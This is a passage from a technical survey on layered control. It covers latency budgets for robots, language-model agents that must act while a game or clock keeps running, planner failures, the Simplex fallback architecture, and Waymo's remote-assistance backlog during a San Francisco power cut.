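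The designer can then choose how often to call the slow part. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared three rules for returning control to a VLM that gives step-by-step instructions: after a fixed number of actions, when a detector reports that the step is complete, or after a time the VLM has estimated in advance. The VLM's estimates worked worst, probably because the fast network takes an unpredictable time to finish a step. Shorter fixed intervals generally improved performance, in contrast to Cui and colleagues' result. The detector also worked well if its error rate was not too high, though it had access to simulator data a real robot would lack.

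The evidence so far suggests that a slow network mostly supplies the instruction when it passes down only a vector. It can correct some mistakes when it checks results and can issue a new step, plan or program. Figure's announcements do not show whether Helix's slow network can correct mistakes this way or mostly supplies the instruction.

### Choosing the rates

A designer can choose rates by working out how much time each hazard allows, starting with the fastest layer.

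1. Calculate the longest latency that still lets the robot stop. Suppose the sensors detect a hazard at distance d, the robot drives at speed v and brakes at rate a, and the hazard approaches at speed h. With a safety margin m, the latency must not exceed

   (d − m − v²/2a − hv/a) / (v + h).

The term v²/2a is the robot's stopping distance, and hv/a is how far the hazard moves while the robot brakes.
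2. Subtract the delays for sensing, computing and starting to brake. Use the longest delays measured in normal operation, not the averages. The remainder is the longest permissible time between measurements. Halve it if the robot must cope with one lost measurement.
3. Check that the loop does not oscillate at this latency. If it does, reduce the speed or the strength of the response.
4. For the planner, calculate the time between detecting a problem and reaching the last point where a new route would help. The sum of the planning interval, the planning time and the time to start the new route must not exceed this. The interval is included because the problem may appear just after the planner has read the map.
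5. If no setting meets these limits, slow the robot down, extend the range of its sensors, or give the decision to a faster layer with a simpler rule, such as stopping.

A delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A person comes out of a doorway 2 metres ahead and walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. While the robot brakes to a stop, it travels 0.25 metres and the person walks 0.75 metres. With a margin of 0.3 metres, that leaves 0.7 metres. The robot and the person approach each other at 2.5 metres per second, so the permissible latency is 0.7/2.5 = 0.28 seconds. If sensing, computing and starting to brake take 0.13 seconds, the robot needs a measurement at least every 0.15 seconds. To cope with a lost measurement, it needs them every 0.075 seconds, or about 13 a second. If the robot drove at 2 metres per second, the permissible latency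 would be negative and no update rate would be fast enough, so it has to slow down near doorways.

The planner has more time. Suppose the robot detects a blocked corridor when it is 5 metres from the last junction, which gives it 5 seconds. Planning takes up to 2 seconds and slowing for the turn takes 0.5 seconds, so the planner has to start a new plan at least every 2.5 seconds.

If planning took 4 seconds, running the planner continuously would make the robot respond too slowly. If a blockage appeared just after one search began, the robot would have to wait for that search and a second one to finish before turning, which would take 8.5 seconds in total. If the planner stayed idle until the robot detected the blockage, the search and turn would take only 4.5 seconds. *Critic in the Loop* (2026) uses this kind of trigger. A monitor examines camera images about 20 times a second and calls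 the slow planner only when necessary.

Monitors can also run at different speeds. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a fast detector for erratic movement and a slow vision-language model for lack of progress, which usually develops more slowly and is less urgent.

Contact is the most demanding case. If a fingertip moves at 0.1 metres per second and may press only 1 millimetre into a surface before stopping, the total latency, including the time to stop, must stay below 10 milliseconds. At 200 Hz, waiting for the next force measurement can take up to 5 of those milliseconds. The whole loop has to run at that speed, not just the sensor. In *DAM-VLA* (2026), force readings arrive at 200 Hz, but the network uses them only when it computes new actions, about 8 to 17 times a second. The network may therefore take 60 to 125 milliseconds to account for a sudden contact,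 so a designer would need a separate force loop to meet the 10-millisecond limit.

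## Language-model agents that must think while the world changes

An agent built on a language model may take from a second to several minutes to choose an action. The delay does little harm if the agent is correcting a program, because the program does not change until the agent edits it. In an auction, the agent may spend so long working out a better bid that the sale closes before the bid arrives.

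### The agent loop and the world that waits

Many of these agents use the ReAct loop, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting". Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Second Thought*, divide each turn of the loop into three phases:

1. Thought: the model writes out its reasoning about the situation and the next move.
2. Action: the model writes a command for a tool, such as a search or an edit to a file.
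3. Observation: the environment carries out the command and returns a result, which the program adds to the record that the model reads on the next turn.

This loop can be reactive or deliberative. Like a reactive controller, the agent picks one action at a time after a fresh observation, but it may use its thought to compare several possible sequences of actions.

The loop doesn't limit how long the agent thinks, and neither do most tests, because they freeze the environment until the agent acts. Freezing it suits coding and most other computer work, where little changes between actions, and lets researchers measure the quality of decisions separately from the speed of the model and its server. But an agent that scores well on such a test may not perform as well in an environment that keeps changing.

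*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone whose clock keeps running while they think. In one task, the agent has to message several colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, then order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42%, but completed none of the time-sensitive tasks. At its minimal setting, it completed 5.2% of them. When thinking took no simulated time, GPT-5 at its highest setting completed 34.4% of them. The score of zero was therefore due to slow thinking, but about two thirds of the attempts failed even without the delay.

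### Three games that keep moving

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games built to compare fast and slow agents under time pressure.

| Game | Task | What changes by itself | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cross eight lanes of traffic; a collision sends the player back to the start | Cars | A crossing that needs more steps |
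| Snake | Eat apples without hitting a wall, an obstacle or the snake's own body, which grows with each apple | Apples appear and vanish | More obstacles |
| Overcooked | Cook and serve onion soup with a partner | The partner follows its own script | A longer kitchen counter |

These games measure time in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model generates. The game advances one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at the slowest speed to 4,000 at the fastest. If the agent has no action ready, the player by default keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and stands still in Overcooked.

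Suppose a step lasts 8,000 tokens and the agent thinks for 20,000. The snake moves twice in its old direction before the agent finishes, partway through the third step. Measuring time in tokens makes the test repeatable, because a busy server can't change the result.

The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training in long reasoning, and chose one action at every step. It could still write thousands of tokens before each move, so "reactive" here means only that it answered within the step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and produced a sequence of moves based on the state of the game when it started thinking.

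### The snake that takes the nearest apple

Wen and colleagues describe a game of Snake in which both agents fail. At the third step, the reactive agent heads for the nearest apple. Eating it leaves the snake with no way out, and it crashes three steps later. Heading for the apple is a greedy step, like the robot's drop inside the U-shaped wall.

The planning agent worked out that eating the nearest apple would lead to a collision, and that the apple would last long enough for the snake to eat it later. But while the agent was still reasoning about the first step, the snake moved on by default. The agent then followed an outdated plan and crashed into a wall.

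Wen and colleagues' solution, AgileThinker, runs both models in parallel. The slow model reasons without interruption about a saved state of the game. Towards the end of each step, the fast model reads the latest state and the slow model's reasoning so far, then chooses a move. In the Snake example, the unfinished reasoning already contained the warning about the nearest apple, so the fast model turned towards a safer one. Paired robot networks such as Helix also work at two speeds, but their fast network receives only the slow one's finished output.

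### Scores under time pressure

Wen and colleagues ran each agent 32 times at every setting and scaled each game's scores so that the best run scored 1. The table shows the average over the three games at medium difficulty.

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

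The reactive agent's score doesn't change with step length because it always finishes within the shortest step. But it does poorly in harder games. At 8,000 tokens per step, its average score fell from 0.89 in the easy games to 0.15 in the hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

Running two models brought no benefit in the easy games, where the reactive agent did just as well alone, or with 32,000 tokens per step, where the planning agent did slightly better alone. In Snake with that budget, the planner scored 0.96 and AgileThinker 0.83. A designer should therefore measure how long the planner takes and how often the fast model fails before running both.

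Wen and colleagues also tried to get both speed and foresight from a single model. They made DeepSeek-R1 reactive by cutting off its reasoning at a fixed number of tokens. With a limit of 4,000, it scored 0.01 because it usually had not reached a decision by then. With a limit of 8,000, it scored 0.66 in medium Overcooked, compared with 0.37 for DeepSeek-V3.

In another version, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a short program that chose the moves. This worked well in Freeway, which has so few states that the program could search them directly. On Freeway's hard setting, at 8,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.53, slightly above AgileThinker's 0.51. It did worse in Snake, where a typical program searched only five moves ahead. In Overcooked, successive programs sometimes had different priorities, such as adding an onion to an empty pot or serving a finished soup. Replanning then made the agent alternate repeatedly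 between incompatible actions.

### Dividing the time between the two models

AgileThinker's designer has to decide how much of each step to reserve for the fast model. If the fast model has too little time, it can't use the slow model's reasoning properly. If it has too much, it starts earlier than necessary and misses the latest part of that reasoning.

With 8,000 tokens per step, the best reserve was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked. In each game, this was close to the most the fast model used when it had no limit. A reserve of 500 tokens gave low scores, but AgileThinker beat both single agents over a wide range of settings.

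Part of the two-model agent's advantage could come from having twice the computing power. To check this, Wen and colleagues made the two models take turns on the same token budget. The score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, but rose from 0.54 to 0.58 in Snake. All three scores were still higher than the single agents' scores, so extra computing power explains only a small part of the gain.

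### Six minutes per move

Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real clock and DeepSeek's online service.

| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The ranking held, but at about 0.047 seconds per token, each 8,000-token step took just over six minutes. A full game of 100 steps would take about ten hours. The experiment confirms that tokens are a good substitute for time, but it doesn't show that AgileThinker could play any of these games as fast as a person would.

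Results with a newer model were less clear. Wen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the hard games, with its thinking mode off for the fast part and on for the slow part. At 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker still beat both single agents in all three games. At 4,000 tokens, the reactive agent alone did slightly better than AgileThinker in Freeway (0.47 against 0.45) and clearly better in Overcooked (0.52 against 0.45).

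AgileThinker also needs access to the slow model's reasoning while the model is still writing it, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not provide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Wen and colleagues could pass only the finished plan to the fast model. In medium Freeway, combining the two models this way scored 0.31 at 8,000 tokens per step, compared with 0.25 for planning alone and 0.12 for reacting alone. At 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, it was no better than planning alone.

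### Training one model under time pressure

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, object to fixing the division between thinking and acting in advance. An agent crossing a road can think for longer on an empty stretch than in front of a car. They trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, to make this choice itself. It learned by trial and error in Snake and in Frogger, a road-crossing game like Freeway. Their method, *real-time reasoning training*, has three parts:

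1. Practice in real time. The game keeps moving while the model reasons, so thinking too long can cost it the reward.
2. Observation during reasoning. In the usual agent loop, a new observation arrives only after an action. Here the program inserts every new state into the model's reasoning as soon as the game produces it, so the model can revise its decision before acting.
3. Gradually increasing time pressure. Training starts at 1,600 tokens per step, and the program shortens the step by the same proportion every 40 training rounds. If the target is 50 tokens after 640 rounds, each change shortens the step by about a fifth.

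For each game, Schneider and colleagues trained the model on three tasks and kept a fourth for testing. In Snake, the fourth task was to eat five numbered items in ascending order. The next table shows the share of the available reward the model earned in Snake as they added each technique to those in the rows above.

| Training | Familiar, 200 tokens | Familiar, 100 tokens | Familiar, 50 tokens | Unfamiliar, 200 tokens | Unfamiliar, 100 tokens | Unfamiliar, 50 tokens |
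|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + practice in real time | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observation during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradually increasing pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practice in real time brought the largest gain. New observations helped mainly at 200 tokens per step, perhaps because a shorter step leaves little room to use them. Gradually increasing the time pressure helped most on familiar tasks at the two faster speeds, but added only 3 points on the unfamiliar task at 50 tokens. Each gain's size could depend on the order in which Schneider and colleagues added the techniques. The averages cover 256 game layouts with eight attempts each, so they are precise for these trained models but don't show how much the results of a second training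 run would differ.

### Acting wrongly and acting too late

Schneider and colleagues divided failures into wrong moves and failures to move in time. In the unfamiliar Frogger task, the agent had to cross the road and come back. The table includes a version that had to act at the end of every step during training, even if it had not finished reasoning.

| Training | Tokens per step | Wrong move | Too late | Won |
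|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 200 | 0% | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| Games that wait | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forced to act every step | 200 | 72.2% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Forced to act every step | 50 | 75.8% | 0% | 24.2% |
| Real-time reasoning training | 200 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 91.8% |
| Real-time reasoning training | 50 | 11.7% | 19.0% | 69.3% |

The model trained in games that pause while it thinks reasoned accurately but too slowly. Forcing the model to act removed the delays but caused wrong moves. With more room to think, at 400 tokens per step, the forced version won slightly more often than the new method (97.2% against 94.6%). This success contrasts with Wen and colleagues' result for DeepSeek-R1, which they cut off without first training it to finish within the limit.

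Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker, which earned an average of 18% of the available reward on the unfamiliar tasks in both games, the same as the model trained in games that wait. The forced version earned 61% and the new method earned 83%.

### Why the two sets of results are not comparable

AgileThinker does well in one paper and badly in the other, but the tests differ in almost every important respect.

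| | Real-Time Reasoning Gym | Real-time reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 4,000 to 32,000 | 50 to 400 |
| Starting model for AgileThinker | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-4B, trained in games that wait |
| Collision on the road | Player returns to the start | Game ends |
| Score | Relative to the lowest and highest results in that game | Share of the available reward |

The first difference may be enough to explain the low score. In Wen and colleagues' games, the fast model worked best with 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and did badly with 500. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, the fast model had to finish within a single step, and the longest step was 400 tokens. At 0.047 seconds per token, these steps would last from about 2 to 19 seconds, while the Gym's would last from 3 to 25 minutes. Neither paper tests steps between 400 and 4,000 tokens.

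The two methods also differed in training. The new method was trained under time pressure, while AgileThinker used a model trained only on games that pause until the player moves. The comparison shows that adding a fast thread does not make up for the lack of such training. It doesn't show that one model is better than two, because only the new method was trained under time pressure. A fairer experiment would train AgileThinker's models that way too, then compare the designs at the same speeds.

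### Fixed layers or one model that learns when to think

With two layers, the designer can limit the length of the fast model's answer so that an action is ready at every step, whatever the slow model is doing. A single model that chooses how long to think may act too late. At 50 tokens per step, Schneider and colleagues' model failed to act in time in 19% of the Frogger games. If acting late means a collision, a designer needs a fast layer that always responds, even if the average score is lower. But an answer that arrives on time may still be wrong, as the reactive snake's was.

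The advantage of a single trained model is that it can change the balance from moment to moment. AgileThinker's best division of time differed between games, and it probably differs between quiet and dangerous moments in the same game. But training a single model requires access to its weights and control over the speed of the environment. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can slow down the physical world for training, so a robot would have to learn this way in a simulator. AgileThinker needs no training, but it needs a slow model whose reasoning is visible.

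The slow model can run only when it is needed. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, tested an agent for the shooting game Doom in which a fast model made a decision every half second. The program called a slow reasoning model when the fast model was repeatedly unsure, or when a progress monitor detected that the player was barely moving, failing to carry out commands, repeating itself or finding no new areas. The game kept running while the slow model reasoned, so 12 seconds of reasoning used up 12 seconds of play.

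In 33 games, no version of the agent reached the exit. The agent explored more of the map and opened more doors when it followed the slow model's plans to completion. It also did both under a fixed rule to explore at the same moments, though it died more often with the rule. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from detecting that the agent was stuck. The slow model also mistook ordinary doors for locked ones, because its description of the game didn't distinguish them.

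Calling the slow model when the fast one is unsure works only if low confidence is a sign of error. Bailo compared five fast models of similar accuracy on 600 questions about which command to give. A correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 60% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, where 50% would be chance. Bailo used separate games to choose the fast model and the share of decisions to pass on. Passing the least confident decisions to the slow model raised accuracy by 13 percentage points more than passing on the same share at random, or by 8 points more when the options appeared in shuffled order. In that test, the slow model had as much time as it needed.

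### Current models under a running clock

These experiments used small games and older or very small models, which limits what they show about current agents. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction or booking a cinema seat before someone else takes it. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 44% of tasks in its best run and 36% of tasks in all three runs.

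Tang and colleagues compared three kinds of clock for six of the models, which did not include GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the success rates of two models at a high reasoning setting.

| Clock | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Paused while the model thinks | 70% | 70% |
| Advances one second per 64 tokens | 30% | 34% |
| Real time | 14% | 24% |

Slow servers explain only part of the drop, since most of it remained when the clock counted tokens. More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused, but with the token clock it raised Kimi K3's success rate from 24% to 36% and lowered Claude Opus 5's from 44% to 30%.

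Speed alone was not enough either. OpenAI Decisions, a model that picks from a list of actions, took 1.1 seconds per decision and succeeded in 9% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra took 4.0 seconds at its high setting and succeeded in 43%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average and won 72% of the games, while the best agent won 32%. On the web tasks, people succeeded 7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules.

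GPT-6 Astra, used as an automated judge, attributed 41% of the failures to timing. In 19% the model thought for too long, in 13% it acted when it should have waited or the reverse, and in 9% it missed a change. In one board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, then spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates. These proportions are approximate because the judge was also one of the models under test. The agents also received only one image per second, which makes some fast games harder regardless of how they think.

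These results show that newer models still have trouble with time pressure. The results don't settle the disagreement over layers, because Tang and colleagues tested neither AgileThinker nor real-time reasoning training.

### Coding and web agents

In most coding tasks and many web tasks, the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, so thinking longer adds expense and delay but rarely loses an opportunity. Sun and colleagues use the time when the agent is waiting. After each thought, while the main model writes its command and the tool runs, four copies of the model continue reasoning. They check assumptions, recall earlier instructions, prepare for likely results and suggest alternatives. When the tool's result arrives, the program stops the copies and adds their finished notes to the result.

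Sun and colleagues tested three models on three sets of tasks. The average number of turns fell in all nine combinations, but the success rate rose significantly in only two. Both were on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where Qwen3.6-Plus improved from 39.3% to 51.7% and MiniMax-M3 from 49.4% to 59.6%. Instead making Qwen3.6-Plus think longer before each action gave a success rate of 46.1%.

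On 150 software-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, success rates did not change significantly. Qwen3.6-Plus needed 50.6 turns per task instead of 57.1, and its main thread generated 43% fewer tokens. The copies generate tokens too, so a shorter wait doesn't necessarily mean less computation.

Other agents try to save computation by thinking only when it seems useful. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) lets a model choose at every turn whether to reason first or act immediately. In ReDAct, as Bailo describes it, a small model acts but passes a decision to a larger one when it is too uncertain. On household tasks in ALFWorld and puzzles in MiniGrid, sending about 15% of decisions to the large model was enough to match its performance. An agent can make these choices based on computation alone if its world doesn't change while it decides, but a Frogger player also has to account for the approaching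 car.

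## When the planner is late, wrong or in conflict with the reactive layer

In the game of Snake, the planning agent crashed because the board changed while it was still planning. A planner can also work from a wrong map, choose a poor plan, or send a robot back to a place its reactive layer has just steered it away from. If many machines share a planner, they may all have to wait for an answer. Each of these faults leaves a sign in the machine's log.

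### Bold and cautious agents

An agent that replans more often has fewer stale plans but less time to act. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear at random. The agent earns points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. A *bold* agent finishes its plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and compared the agents' scores.

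Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time rechecking plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they noticed new holes and gave up on those that had vanished, while bold agents kept walking towards them.

The time spent planning also matters. Suppose a warehouse robot fetches parcels, each a 60-second drive away, and other robots may take a parcel before it arrives. Planning takes half a second. The bold robot plans once per trip. The cautious robot stops to plan before every 5 seconds of driving, or 12 times on a full trip. A third robot plans once and has a monitor that needs little computation and reports at once if the parcel has gone. If the time a parcel remains available is exponentially distributed, the robots fetch the following numbers of parcels per hour.

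| Average time a parcel stays available | Bold | Cautious | Replans when the parcel goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 54 | 51 | 57 |
| 1 minute | 22 | 29 | 34 |
| 30 seconds | 8 | 14 | 18 |

If planning took 2 seconds instead of half a second, the bold robot would beat the cautious one in all three rows, though only narrowly in the last two. The third robot would still do best.

*A General Architecture for Flexible Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis, Cucco and Fisher, describes a design that works like the third robot. A decision-making program registers the facts it needs, and the rest of the software notifies it when one of them changes. It can also request other facts. It reasons again only if something crucial changes or fails, so routine sensor data does not overload it. The weakness is that the designer has to choose the facts in advance, so a robot that monitors only its own parcel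 will drive past a nearer one.

An engineer can detect a stale plan by storing the state the planner started from and the facts the plan relies on, then comparing them with the current state when the plan arrives. Some of the difference is predictable. If planning takes 2 seconds and the robot drives at 1 metre per second, the robot will be 2 metres past the plan's starting point when the plan arrives. The planner can avoid this by starting from where the robot will be in 2 seconds.

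### The planner's own local optima

Some planners start with a rough path and improve it through small changes, so they can get stuck in the same way as a reactive controller. Suppose the flat wall from the potential-field example extended from y = −3 to y = 9. From (6, 0), the shortest route round the southern end is 9.2 metres, and the shortest round the northern end is 19.9 metres. A planner whose first path goes north will shorten that path to 19.9 metres and stop, because small changes could reach the southern route only by moving the path through the wall.

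A designer can recognize this fault when the planner returns a plan with a much better objective value after starting from a different path. The designer can therefore give the planner one starting path on each side of the obstacle, or use a coarse grid search to choose the side before the planner refines the path.

At the original wall, a planner that looks only 3 metres ahead keeps the robot at (5, 0) and logs a series of new plans that all end there. A longer horizon would fix this but takes more computation. The designer can instead have the planner score the end of each path by the remaining driving distance on its map. A path that ends at (5, 0) leaves 9 metres to drive, while one that heads for the wall's corner leaves 6.2 metres, so the planner chooses the corner.

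The map may be wrong. Suppose a room has two doors, 40 metres apart along a corridor, and the goal inside is equally far from both. The robot finds door A closed, marks it on the map and sets off for door B at 1 metre per second. The program deletes the mark after 15 seconds because somebody may have opened the door. By then the robot is 15 metres from A and 25 metres from B, so the planner sends it back to A, which is still closed. The robot keeps repeating this trip and never gets in, even though every plan is the best one for the current map.

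In the log, the planner keeps choosing a route that has already failed. If the mark lasted longer than 20 seconds, the robot would be past the halfway point when the mark expired and would continue to B. The designer therefore has to base the expiry time on how long the alternative route takes as well as on how often people open doors.

A failed action doesn't always show which part of the model is wrong. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that repeatedly fails to pick up an object. The cause could be the arm, the gripper, the camera or the software that recognises objects. If the evidence points to the camera, the decision-making program switches to two less precise cameras. It then records the loss of accuracy and checks whether the robot can still achieve its goals. Replanning without that diagnosis would probably lead to another failed grasp.

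### When the layers undo each other's work

The two layers together can also trap a robot when neither would do so alone. For example, a robot may face a long stack of pallets, where the route round the left end is 20 metres long and the route round the right end is 20.4 metres. Both routes begin along the face of the stack. The planner chooses left, but a person is standing on that side, so the reactive layer moves the robot 1 metre to the right. From there, the left route is 21 metres and the right route is 19.4, so the planner chooses right. A trolley is in the way on that side, so the reactive layer moves the robot 1 metre back to the left, and the planner chooses left again.

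An engineer can recognise this conflict when the plan keeps changing direction while the robot stays in a small area. One of Wen and colleagues' agents did something similar in Overcooked, where successive programs had different priorities.

Hysteresis solves the problem: the planner switches routes only when the new one is shorter by a fixed margin. A sidestep of s metres changes the length of each route by at most s, so it changes the difference between them by at most 2s. For sidesteps of up to 1 metre, a margin of 2 metres is enough. With this margin, the robot may sometimes take a route up to 2 metres longer than necessary.

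The robot must still be able to abandon a route. With the margin, it keeps trying to go left, and if the person doesn't move, it stays where it is. A progress monitor should then mark the left route as blocked, and the planner should ignore the margin when a route is blocked.

In *RADIC*, Kramer and Scheutz link the layers with a component that commits the robot to following the planner's list of waypoints in order. It ignores each waypoint until the robot has come close to all the earlier ones. This prevents the robot from switching between waypoints, but if a chair stands on one of them, all the later ones remain inactive. Kramer and Scheutz suggest adding a check that detects when the robot has failed to reach a waypoint.

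RADIC intercepts the reactive layer's motor commands, converts them into a direction, and adds the direction of the next waypoint. It needs only small changes to either layer, so a designer can connect two existing programs. In navigation experiments on a robot, it performed at least as well as a widely used hybrid system and needed less computation. But two opposite directions can still cancel, as in a potential field, and adding them doesn't determine which layer should take priority when they disagree.

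### Which layer has the last word

In Brooks's subsumption architecture, a higher layer can replace a lower layer's messages, whereas in Tooth and Rocky III it only gives advice. Gat quotes Hartley, who had tried subsumption and criticised it: "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels." Hartley also found that deciding which of two behaviours was higher could be completely artificial.

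Neither layer should always win, as these cases show.

| Situation | Reactive layer | Planner | Which should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steps into the robot's planned path | Stop | Keep going | Reactive layer |
| The floor ends at a staircase missing from the map | Stop | Keep going | Reactive layer |
| The robot is stuck behind the flat wall | Head for the goal | Go north | Planner |
| A car has stopped on a railway crossing | Stay stopped | Drive off | Planner |

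In the first two cases, the reactive layer has newer information and the danger is immediate. In the last two, the reactive layer can't predict the consequence of its own rule. A designer should therefore assign authority separately for each command instead of giving one layer priority for all commands. The planner's authority should also expire unless the planner renews it, as Brooks's overrides did after a set time. Otherwise, a planner crash could leave a reactive layer switched off.

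### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, backs up a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller, such as a planner or a neural network, normally runs the machine. A decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the motors.

The switching condition depends on the *recoverable set*, R. This contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the machine within its safety limits. At each check, the decision module works out which states the complex controller could reach before the next check, and switches to the simple controller if

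Reach(x, Δt) ⊄ R,

where x is the current state and Δt is the time between checks. In words, it switches if even one of the reachable states is outside R. If the module waited until the machine had left R, the simple controller might no longer be able to save it.

Suppose the simple controller just brakes, and the danger is a wall at distance d. The robot drives at speed v, and the complex controller can accelerate it at up to a. The brakes act immediately and slow the robot at rate b. The module must switch if

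d < vΔt + ½aΔt² + (v + aΔt)²/2b.

The first two terms are the distance the robot could cover before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the speed it could have reached by then. With v = 1 metre per second, a and b both 2 metres per second squared, and checks every 0.1 seconds, the module must switch at 0.47 metres, although the robot could stop within 0.25 metres from its current speed. With checks every half second, the switching distance rises to 1.75 metres, so a slow decision module takes control from the planner much earlier than necessary.

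A safety filter changes a command as little as possible, while Simplex replaces the whole controller. Simplex needs a separate condition for returning control. If the complex controller resumes as soon as the robot is inside R again, it may drive straight back towards the wall, and the two controllers will keep alternating. To avoid this, the designer can require a larger distance from the wall before the complex controller resumes. Frequent takeovers are a sign that the complex controller has a wrong model or a poor plan.

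Simplex protects only against dangers included in the definition of R. It also needs a fallback that is safe. Braking does not protect a car on a railway crossing, and in the Cruise collision the car dragged the pedestrian while performing its fallback manoeuvre.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

A planner that gives good answers can still fail if it receives too many requests. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog and delayed the responses.

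According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to rise well above normal. Cars waited for answers, some of them at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

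The company and the city differ on how much harm this did. A Waymo representative told the commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars.

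Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, which is at least 35 for each staff member on duty. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention a network failure.

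City officials had trouble reporting the problem because Waymo's hotline for first responders was also overloaded. They called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

### How a backlog grows

Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose 80 requests arrive every minute and the staff can answer 40. The backlog grows by 40 a minute, so after ten minutes 400 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits ten minutes. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, the staff need 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

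If an alarm went off after one minute, only 40 cars would be waiting, and the company could clear the backlog in two minutes by reducing new requests to 20 a minute. The alarm should therefore respond to the rate of requests, which rises before waiting times get long. A real backlog would grow more slowly than this one, since a waiting car doesn't make new requests.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. He speculates that poor handling of the queue could have made delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. A designer could put cars that block an ambulance or other robotaxis at the front of the queue.

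Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This addresses the main cause but also removes some human checks. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the number of times staff told a car not to proceed, so outsiders can't judge how much those checks improved safety.

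Extra staff would help too. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, has said the government should require backup remote operations for such emergencies. But a company that staffs for an average day will always be short of people when one event makes hundreds of cars request help at once. The car's behaviour while it waits therefore matters as much as the length of the queue. If it requested help before reaching the intersection, or pulled out of traffic first, a late response would delay its passenger without blocking the road. Smith has argued that the definition of the minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard.

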